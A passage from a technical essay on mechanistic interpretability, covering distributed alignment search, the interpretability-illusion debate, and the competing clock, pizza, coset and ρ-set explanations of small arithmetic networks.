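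Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply this kind of doubt to the whole field of mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think it unlikely that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short account might describe the main pattern, but it would leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and the dangers are often in those cases. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. They also suspect that the field attracts researchers who like neatness.

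The compression argument is strong against short explanations of an entire model but weaker against short explanations of one behaviour. A network with thousands of weights may use a few of them to compute XOR, and a single line can describe that part completely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that neural networks, like organisms, have mechanisms at many levels, so researchers can look for mechanisms without having to explain everything in terms of the smallest parts. They also take the pragmatic view of rival explanations and reject the assumption that each network has one true decomposition.

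Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying patterns across many units and using them, for example, to make models more honest. This avoids tracing circuits, but the preference for human concepts remains because the researcher picks a concept like honesty before looking for it.

Networks may also differ in how legible they are. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) reports that Olah expected legibility to fall, rise and fall again as models became more capable. Very simple models would be easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones would have muddled concepts because they lacked the capacity for better ones. Models stronger than these would form crisp concepts that people recognise, but as models surpassed human abilities, their concepts would become increasingly alien. If this conjecture is right, success in explaining today's models is only weak evidence that much stronger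 ones can be explained.

### What a successful search is worth

These arguments concern how likely a legible explanation is to be true before anyone looks for one. Finding one should raise that probability only if the search would have been less likely to succeed on a network that works differently.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 networks run a certain textbook algorithm and the other 70 solve the task in some other way. A research team looks for the algorithm in each network, and its search returns a convincing account 90% of the time whether or not the network runs the algorithm. The team therefore finds accounts for 27 of the 30 networks that run it and 63 of the 70 that don't. Of these 90 accounts, 27 are correct, or 30%, which is the proportion the team could have assumed without searching.

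| Search | Accounts found among the 30 that run the algorithm | Accounts found among the 70 that do not | Share of accounts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| Never misses a real case | 30 | 63 | 32% |
| Fewer false successes | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Fewer false successes, more misses | 18 | 7 | 72% |

Making the search better at finding the algorithm where it exists barely helps, but cutting the false successes from 90% to 10% helps a lot, even if the stricter search misses 40% of the real cases. A failed search also becomes evidence that the algorithm is absent. In the third row, the search finds nothing in 66 networks, and only three of them run the algorithm.

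A team can reach a false success rate of about 90% even if each of its tests has a much lower one. If each combination of algorithm and alignment map has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and the team tries ten independent combinations, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Readers who learn only about the one that passed will think the false success rate was 20%. Fixing the candidates in advance, or at least reporting all of them, would let readers correct for this.

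Researchers can also estimate the rate by running the same search on networks known not to use the algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues did with untrained language models. Their flexible maps succeeded on those models too, so success with such a map is almost no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a similar check from 2020 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values.

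A random network is an easy test to pass, however, because it can't do the task at all. A harder test is a network that does the task perfectly by another method, such as an XOR network built to run Formula 2 when the team is looking for Formula 1. If the search finds Formula 1 there too, it can find a formula that a network doesn't use, so finding Formula 1 in the original network doesn't show that the network uses it.

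## What can be found when researchers supply the algorithm in advance?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a widely used tool for finding a particular algorithm, such as Formula 1, inside a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS learns where the network could be storing the algorithm's variables, but the researcher has to supply the algorithm.

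### How distributed alignment search works

1. The researcher writes a high-level model of the task, with named variables.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the researcher works out what the high-level model would output on the base if one variable took its value from the source.
3. The researcher picks a layer of the network and decides how many coordinates the variable may occupy.
4. A program runs the network on both inputs, rotates the two activation vectors, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
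5. If the network's output differs from the predicted one, the program adjusts the rotation slightly to bring them closer. It never changes the network or the high-level model.
6. After many rounds, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), repeats the procedure for any other high-level models and compares the scores.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that computes AND to show why the rotation matters. Their algorithm copies each input into its own variable and outputs 1 if both variables are 1. The network's weights instead rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units mixes both inputs. The network outputs 1 if the two units' activations add up to more than 1.8.

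| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Base with unit 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | 1 |

If the base takes its first variable from the source, both variables are 1 and the algorithm predicts an output of 1. Swapping unit 1 gives an output of 0, because it transfers only part of the first input. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees separates the two inputs, and swapping the first new coordinate gives an output of 1.

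In the pair-matching network, where rotation had revealed two equality checks, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm with both checks. Searching through groups of individual units reached at most 60%. Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose only inner variable is the identity of the first object. In principle it solves the task just as well, but its IIA never exceeded 55%, where chance is 50%.

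An algorithm can get a perfect score even when the network doesn't store one of its variables. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second got an IIA of 100%. But when the researchers searched inside the coordinates assigned to that variable, they could isolate the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that BERT stored the two words there and not the relation between them. Swapping both words at once has the same effect as swapping the relation, so the original test gave the same result either way, and the researchers found the error only because they thought of a second hypothesis to test.

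### Four ways to check a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and gave it a price such as 3.50. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They proposed four algorithms and searched for each with a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates a variable needs.

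| Candidate | Inner variables | Values in the example | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Is the price above the lower bound? | Yes | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and Right Boundary | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | Yes, yes | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point Distance | The middle of the range | 4.925 | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket Identity | The whole range | 1.30 to 8.55 | 72% | about 60% |

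The two boundary algorithms don't conflict, because "Left Boundary" only leaves the upper-bound check to the final step. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task with these checks and that the other two candidates are inaccurate.

They had good reasons to think the high scores weren't luck. An alignment trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the best IIA by only a few points. They also ran the search on an untrained model of the same size, which couldn't do the task at all. Its IIA reached 69% but fell to 0% on all of these further checks.

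A middling score like the 69% also tells us little. It is close to what the two losing candidates scored on Alpaca, and a program that always gives the most common answer would get 66%. Yet Wu and colleagues took a similar score as a good sign. On prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, "Left and Right Boundary" had a best IIA of 71%, and they suggested that the same mechanism was at work and had narrowly missed the right answer. The scores followed much the same pattern across layers and words as before, which gives their suggestion some support, but the 71% alone could also mean that Alpaca was not using that mechanism.

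A network can also score high while running an algorithm that nobody proposed. Suppose a network subtracts the lower bound from the price, subtracts the price from the upper bound, multiplies the two differences and outputs "yes" if the product is positive. This always gives the right answer without any separate yes-or-no checks. We can still align "Left Boundary" with the price minus the lower bound, and count any positive number as "above the lower bound". Swaps then match the prediction unless the source price is below its range and the base price is above its own. In that case, both differences are negative, so their product is positive and the network outputs "yes" where "Left Boundary" predicts "no". If a quarter of all prices are below the range and a quarter are above it, this happens in one swap out of sixteen, for an IIA of about 94%, which is higher than "Left Boundary" scored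 on Alpaca.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can test only the algorithms they think of, and all four of their candidates are ways a person might check a price.

### Does the search find a variable or create one?

Even if the algorithm is right, DAS may locate a variable somewhere the network doesn't normally store it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x from input to output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, as it could change the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

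| Swap from source 5 into base 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal is a rotated coordinate that moves the first two units by equal amounts. It differs between the two inputs because the first unit does. Swapping its value spreads that difference over both units, which activates the dormant second unit. The diagonal therefore gets the same perfect IIA as the third unit, although information never flows through the second unit on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

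They found a similar case in GPT-2 on the task of naming the person who receives the drink. Earlier work had suggested that the model tracks which of the two names comes first, and that one block of units in the middle of the network contributes little to this. Using DAS, they nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to hold the order of the names. Swapping this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, while swapping the entire block slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

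DAS also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Swapping this one reversed the model's preference, even after the researchers removed the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as faithful, so they object only to relying on the search by itself.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that good directions would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. By their calculation, even the third unit of the toy network fails, because the output after the swap is 1.8 instead of 5. But this figure depends on the direction's length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1, and what remains of the third unit's direction in the reply has a length of only about 0.45. Rescaled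 to length 1, it gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The diagonal passes too, because every direction that affects this network's output points the same way once its disconnected part is removed. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, so the evidence for an illusion has to come from language models.

Wu and colleagues point out that swapping the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, since they routinely see much higher scores, such as about 85% on Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the shift in the model's preference, arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three parts that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that a preference can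 halve without mattering, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

Makelov and colleagues also reported illusions in a test of factual knowledge, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work on other facts, and that it matches an uninteresting algorithm, which returns the source's answer.

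The two groups agree on much of the mathematics. Wu and colleagues describe the toy network as copying its input in two ways, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the diagonal and the third unit trade places after a suitable rotation. The groups disagree about whether a variable has to lie on a path that the network normally uses. It should if the goal is to learn how GPT-2 chooses a name. A direction with a large effect is then suspect if the whole block containing it has almost no effect. IIA alone doesn't reveal this mismatch, and a researcher who expected to find the order of the names might not look further.

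### Loosening the restriction

Several groups have tried to rely less on a single algorithm chosen in advance. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) allow different algorithms for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 to add three numbers and listed what it might represent partway through: the numbers separately, the sum of any two, or the total. Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each number separately. By layer 11, it could locate only the total. In between, most candidates had middling scores, and the sum of the first two numbers scored best among the pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right.

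Pîslar and colleagues took the middling scores to mean that the network handles inputs in different ways. Their combined model assigns each input to one of the listed algorithms, or to a model with no inner variables if none of them fits. Leaving more inputs unexplained raises the IIA but weakens the hypothesis, because a model with no inner variables is faithful to any network that gets the right answers. At every level of faithfulness, the combined models explained more inputs than single algorithms did. Researchers still write the list of algorithms and decide how much faithfulness to give up for a stronger hypothesis.

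In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the failures of a hypothesis to improve it. They link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Geiger and colleagues had already searched for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm holds. Li and colleagues also study what separates the inputs where it holds from those where it fails.

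They tested this on a network trained to compute (A AND B) OR C, starting with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. The hypothesis had an IIA of 78% at one place in the network. In nearly all the inputs in the main group, "A AND B" was false, so the answer was just C. The researchers therefore added "A AND B" as a variable, repeated the procedure and found A. This gave them the whole formula, and evidence for it over (A OR C) AND (B OR C), which gives the same answers. The procedure can therefore lead to variables that the starting hypothesis lacked, but the researchers recognised these variables by checking the groups against A, B and C, which they already knew.

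A second experiment suggests that a network's own features might show where a hypothesis holds more accurately than a rule a person can state. A language model read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a particular cup. The hypothesis that it finds the answer by the statement's position in the list worked for the first three statements and the last, but not for those in the middle. When Li and colleagues used those positions to select the inputs on which the hypothesis holds, its IIA on them was 90%. When they used features of the network found by a sparse autoencoder instead, the IIA was 98%.

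Sorting inputs can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Li and colleagues looked for a variable that stores the language spoken in a city and found an IIA of only 14.3%. Within groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities, it was about 98%. But when both cities share a language, the hypothesis predicts that a swap will change nothing, so a swap that has no effect would pass the test. The groups help show where the variable fails, which is how the researchers use them, but they are poor evidence that it exists. Li and colleagues say their method still requires someone to choose a task and a starting hypothesis.

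In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to do without a starting hypothesis. They point out that nobody could write down candidate algorithms for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Their method assumes that many units influence one another through a few hidden factors, and learns the factors from data. To make the result unique, each factor must have at least one unit that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one unit that it alone influences. They prove that the pattern of connections then determines the factors' links, except for the order of the factors.

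The factors' values are less certain. If the relationships are suitably linear, the method can recover the values except for their scale and zero point, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Otherwise, any reversible relabelling of the values fits equally well. On artificial data where linear recovery was possible, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

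People therefore choose assumptions about structure instead of an algorithm. They also decide how sparse the connections should be, and Saulus and colleagues suggest basing that decision on prior knowledge. People use human concepts again when they interpret what a factor means. For a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6, the researchers used divisibility by 2 and by 3 as reference concepts because a person would check those.

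Goyal, Daumé and colleagues write in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that training a search on labelled concepts favours simple concepts that people know how to annotate, such as tense or pronoun use. All these methods try to reduce that bias. Their method needs only groups of outputs. It looks for a few directions in the activations such that changing one of them is enough to move some inputs from one group to another. In an artificial test based on real biographies, the groups depended on a person's gender and the income level of their occupation. The method separated these two factors better than sparse autoencoders did, even when the researchers picked the best autoencoder feature for each factor.

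Goyal and colleagues then applied their method to a model that refuses some requests. They divided requests into three groups by the probability of refusal and set the method to find two directions. Afterwards, they plotted requests from datasets of harmful, harmless and only seemingly harmful prompts, and interpreted the directions as "harmfulness" and "topic". So the researchers still chose the groups, the number of directions and the names. The method searches without familiar concepts, but the researchers used such concepts to interpret the results. They had no known answer to compare the names with, and they could not check the assumption that a single change is enough.

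### Hypotheses that can fail

All sciences test hypotheses that people have thought of, and stating an algorithm in advance also has the advantage that a test can show it is wrong. "Mid-point Distance" predicted what Alpaca would output after each swap, and many of those predictions were false. The algorithm based on the first object's identity failed in the same way. If a researcher looks at a plot and labels a direction "topic", the label can't be tested like this until someone says what should happen when the direction changes.

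This defence works only if researchers accept a low score as a refutation. If they respond to every failure by allowing a more flexible map, almost no algorithm can fail, as the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies. A narrower claim can fail, namely that with a linear map of a given size at one of a few named layers, this algorithm will predict the effects of swaps on new inputs. Researchers would have to choose the type and size of map and the layers before they see the score.

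Even then, refuting some candidate explanations doesn't establish that the best remaining one is correct. How strongly the result supports it depends on how good the alternatives were, and researchers studying small arithmetic networks kept thinking of new alternatives after the first explanation had seemed complete.

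## What happened when small arithmetic networks were explained more than once?

Researchers have repeatedly studied two kinds of small arithmetic network. One kind adds numbers that wrap around, as the hours do on a clock, and the other combines ways of shuffling a few objects. The networks have only a few layers, every input has a known right answer, and mathematicians understood both tasks long before anyone trained a network on them. These conditions are nearly ideal for explaining a network, yet researchers have proposed at least three explanations for each kind.

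### The clock

Modular addition gives the remainder after a sum is divided by a fixed number, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of all pairs. The network memorised these first and only much later began to get the other pairs right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

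They concluded that the trained network works like this:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle ka and stores the coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka).
2. Its middle layers combine the coordinates of a and b into those of the sum, using identities such as cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, of cos(k(a + b − c)). The score is highest for the right answer, because the angle is then zero.

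The network uses five circles, each with its own frequency: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of the circle, and k is the corresponding angle. With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high is only 1/113 of a turn away from the right answer (8 × 14 = 112), so it scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. But at frequency 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong answer scores about 1.4.

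The evidence for this account was strong. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and using it in place of the network's own logits cut the error by about 80%. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The account, later nicknamed the clock, is also very legible to anyone who knows some trigonometry.

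### The pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two transformers that add numbers from 0 to 58. One had normal attention, the step in which a transformer computes how much weight to give each part of its input. The other always gave both numbers equal weight. This difference matters because attention can help with step 2 of the clock, which multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Both networks put the numbers on circles, but the one with equal weights did not behave like a clock.

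Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 + 5 and 12 + 8 both give 8. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and the midpoint of 12 and 8 lies towards 10, on the opposite side. Doubling either 4 or 10 gives 8. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the midpoint.

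The two algorithms produce different logits:

Clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the twelve-hour clock, k is 30 degrees, and we can compare two pairs that both add up to 8:

| Pair | a − b | Clock, answer 8 | Clock, answer 9 | Pizza, answer 8 | Pizza, answer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | −2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
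| (1, 7) | −6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A pizza on one circle therefore doesn't distinguish 8 from any other answer, while a clock works equally well for this pair and the other. The test is whether the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. It clearly did in the network with constant attention, but not in the one with normal attention.

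Another test compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. In the pizza algorithm the logit responds to both in the same way, but in the clock algorithm it generally doesn't. The similarity between the two responses averaged 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the other network.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula could easily have concluded from the 75% that the network was a slightly noisy clock. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, which fail on different pairs, it got 91.4% right.

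They also trained many networks with attention set between constant and normal. As attention got closer to normal, the algorithm the networks learned changed rather sharply from pizza to clock. In wider networks, this change happened closer to normal attention. So a modest change in architecture seemed to change the algorithm, although every network in the comparison added perfectly.

### Rectangles under a curve

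Neither account explained how the network's inner layer computes its output. Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that it doubles the midpoint's angle, but only by running every input through it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the layer as approximating an integral.

Each unit in the layer applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Yip and colleagues found that each unit works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, a fixed shift of the angle. The weight from the unit to each answer also follows a wave, and its phase is almost exactly 2φ. Adding up all the units then approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

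∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the clock's logit, apart from the constant. Each unit contributes one rectangle under the curve. If a, b and c are all 0, the exact value is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced units would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693. The network has 512 units, divided among its frequencies. Yip and colleagues used this interpretation to calculate limits on the layer's error from its weights, without running every input, and found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

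They also explained why the logits of supposed pizza networks often looked more like a clock's, with little dependence on a − b. These networks use additional circles at twice each main frequency, which help when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these companion circles but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. By their formula, a companion circle adds −cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c)). For the right answer, this is −0.5 for the pair (3, 5) and 1 for the pair (1, 7). If the network adds it at half strength, the totals are 0.62 and 0.50 instead of 0.87 and 0. A network that uses only pizzas can therefore look nearly like a clock on the test meant to distinguish them.

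### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if an hour from 1 to 12 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. Of those, only 8 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4, so the two remainders together identify the hour.

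They first expected networks to use the theorem itself whenever the modulus can be split into suitable factors. Early results seemed to support this, because the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency alongside others that did not divide it, and the units at both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The theorem also can't break down a prime modulus such as 59 or 113 (the modulus in Nanda's network).

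McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the requirement that the numbers in a coset be exactly equivalent. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, the numbers 0, 6 and 12 lie at exactly the same point on the circle, and a unit that follows a cosine gives 1 for all three. With a modulus of 67, the three points are only close together, and the unit gives 1, 0.996 and 0.982. They call such a group an approximate coset. In their approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the right answer is the number that all of these approximate cosets share.

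This predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did for both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, nearly every unit in every architecture followed a simple sum of one wave in a and one in b. This result covers hundreds of differently trained networks, but the algorithm is so general that it leaves out the differences between clock and pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but the approximate theorem doesn't predict that (1, 7) will be harder than (3, 5).

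In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, much of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then questioned whether the clock networks had ever been clocks. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, they plotted the combined inputs to all the units that share a frequency, for every pair of numbers. If attention had already added the angles, as in a clock, the points should form a circle with one position per sum. Instead, both networks produced a filled disc, with each pair at the midpoint between its two numbers' positions. They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and found that normal and constant attention led to very similar arrangements. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

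Their own data suggest a milder conclusion. They report that in networks with normal attention, a few units in this layer carry a clock-like term, so attention performs a little of the multiplication. When they repeated Zhong and colleagues' two measurements, the one comparing responses to a and b still separated the architectures clearly on average, though not in every case. The disc is good evidence that both kinds of network begin by averaging, but it doesn't show that they finish in the same way.

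### Shuffling three cards

The second history concerns groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and each operation can be undone by one in the set. The six ways of shuffling three cards form a group. If the cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Reversing the order of the swaps gives ACB and then CAB, so order matters, unlike in addition. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order.

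Representation theory turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. To check a possible answer, we multiply the matrices of the two shuffles, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, the trace, counts the cards that are back where they started. If the true answer is BCA, then BCA scores 3, BAC scores 1 and CAB scores 0.

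We can get the same scores without any matrices. The two shuffles that leave A in first place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Its cosets are three pairs of shuffles, grouped by where A ends up. Similar cosets group the shuffles by where B or C ends up. To score a possible answer, we count the placements it shares with the true one. BCA shares all three with itself, BAC shares only the B in first place, and CAB shares none. The scores are 3, 1 and 0, so nobody could tell from them alone which method a network uses.

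### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on the 120 shuffles of five objects and proposed that the networks multiply matrices and take the trace. The clock is a special case of this algorithm, since rotations can also be written as matrices. Chughtai et al. describe the clock's trigonometry as ad hoc by comparison.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One assigns each shuffle a 4 × 4 matrix, and the other assigns it 1 or −1, depending on whether the shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The network's input vectors consisted almost entirely of entries from these matrices. After a change of coordinates, the researchers also recovered the matrix of the combined shuffle from the inner layer. Removing the part of the layer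 that held this matrix ruined the network's performance, while replacing it with the exact matrix entries reduced the error by 70%. They found similar results for seven groups and two architectures.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most units took only a few distinct values before the ReLU, and that each value belonged to one coset. For example, with three cards, a unit that tests whether A ends up third might assign the values 2, 0 and −2 to the first, second and third positions. It takes the value of the position where the first shuffle puts A, then subtracts the value of the position that the second shuffle moves to third.

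| Shuffles | First shuffle moves A to | Second shuffle moves to third place | Unit before ReLU | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap first two, then last two | second (0) | second (0) | 0 | BCA |
| Swap last two, then first two | first (2) | third (−2) | 4 | CAB |

The values cancel to zero only when the two positions match, which means A is third. The ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect them. With enough units for different cards and positions, the network can compute the whole order.

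Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. When they reversed the sign of the values for one of the two shuffles, matching values no longer cancelled and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both left it at 100%. In the most telling test, they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4 instead of 0. If zero means "match" and everything else means "no match", this should improve the network. The average error fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

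They also re-examined the earlier evidence. They argued that the logits follow the trace because counting shared cosets gives nearly the same numbers, and that the input vectors are concentrated on particular representations because functions that are constant on cosets are too. They agreed with Chughtai and colleagues about the even-or-odd number, but found no evidence that the networks store larger matrices or multiply them.

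This last disagreement may be partly about alignment maps. Chughtai and colleagues recovered their matrices by changing coordinates. Stander and colleagues looked mainly at individual units, where the matrices could be present but not visible, like the equality checks in the pair-matching network.

### Corners of a triangle

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, a different group from the Wu and colleagues who studied Alpaca, found structure that both accounts had missed. In the three-card case, every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle with corners labelled A, B and C, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. The matrix moves the whole plane, but it only rearranges the corners among themselves. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set, after the Greek letter rho,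 which stands for a representation. For five objects, the set has five points in four dimensions.

The matrices and the cosets are then two aspects of one structure. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the three-card unit are, up to scale, the heights of the triangle's corners when one corner is level with the centre. The coset account had required only that matching values cancel, so 50, 1 and −3 would have worked as well. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's response to one input comes from a ρ-set exactly when it is both a mixture of entries from one representation and constant on cosets. Each earlier group had noticed one of these properties. Wu and colleagues added that a complete circuit has a unit for every pair of points and measures all the heights in the same direction.

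Their account also explained a result that had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned one representation much more often than another, although both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the common one, so a complete circuit needs 25 units, while the rare one has 10 points and needs 100 units. Across all the representations, how often the networks learned each one tracked the size of its smallest ρ-set, not the size of its matrices.

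To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues adapted a method called compact proofs. A program receives a network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It works out how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the next best in the idealised network.
3. It calculates from the weights how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
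4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

If the right answer leads by 5 and the difference can't exceed 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 7, the input doesn't count, even if the network gets it right. The program could run all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, but this would require no understanding of the network. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time. The ρ-set account does so because its idealised network treats all pairs alike, which means a single run gives the lead for every pair.

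Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffles of five objects. With the ρ-set account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy every time, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either. However, a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a program may do so too cautiously.

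The ρ-set account also failed on about half of the networks. In many of these, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from the account, such as missing pairs of points or heights measured in inconsistent directions. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had described, so nobody could tell from those properties alone which networks worked differently.

Interventions might not have revealed a problem with the coset account either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the account could not apply, and found effects in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it less than it seemed.

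### Where the familiar mathematics came in

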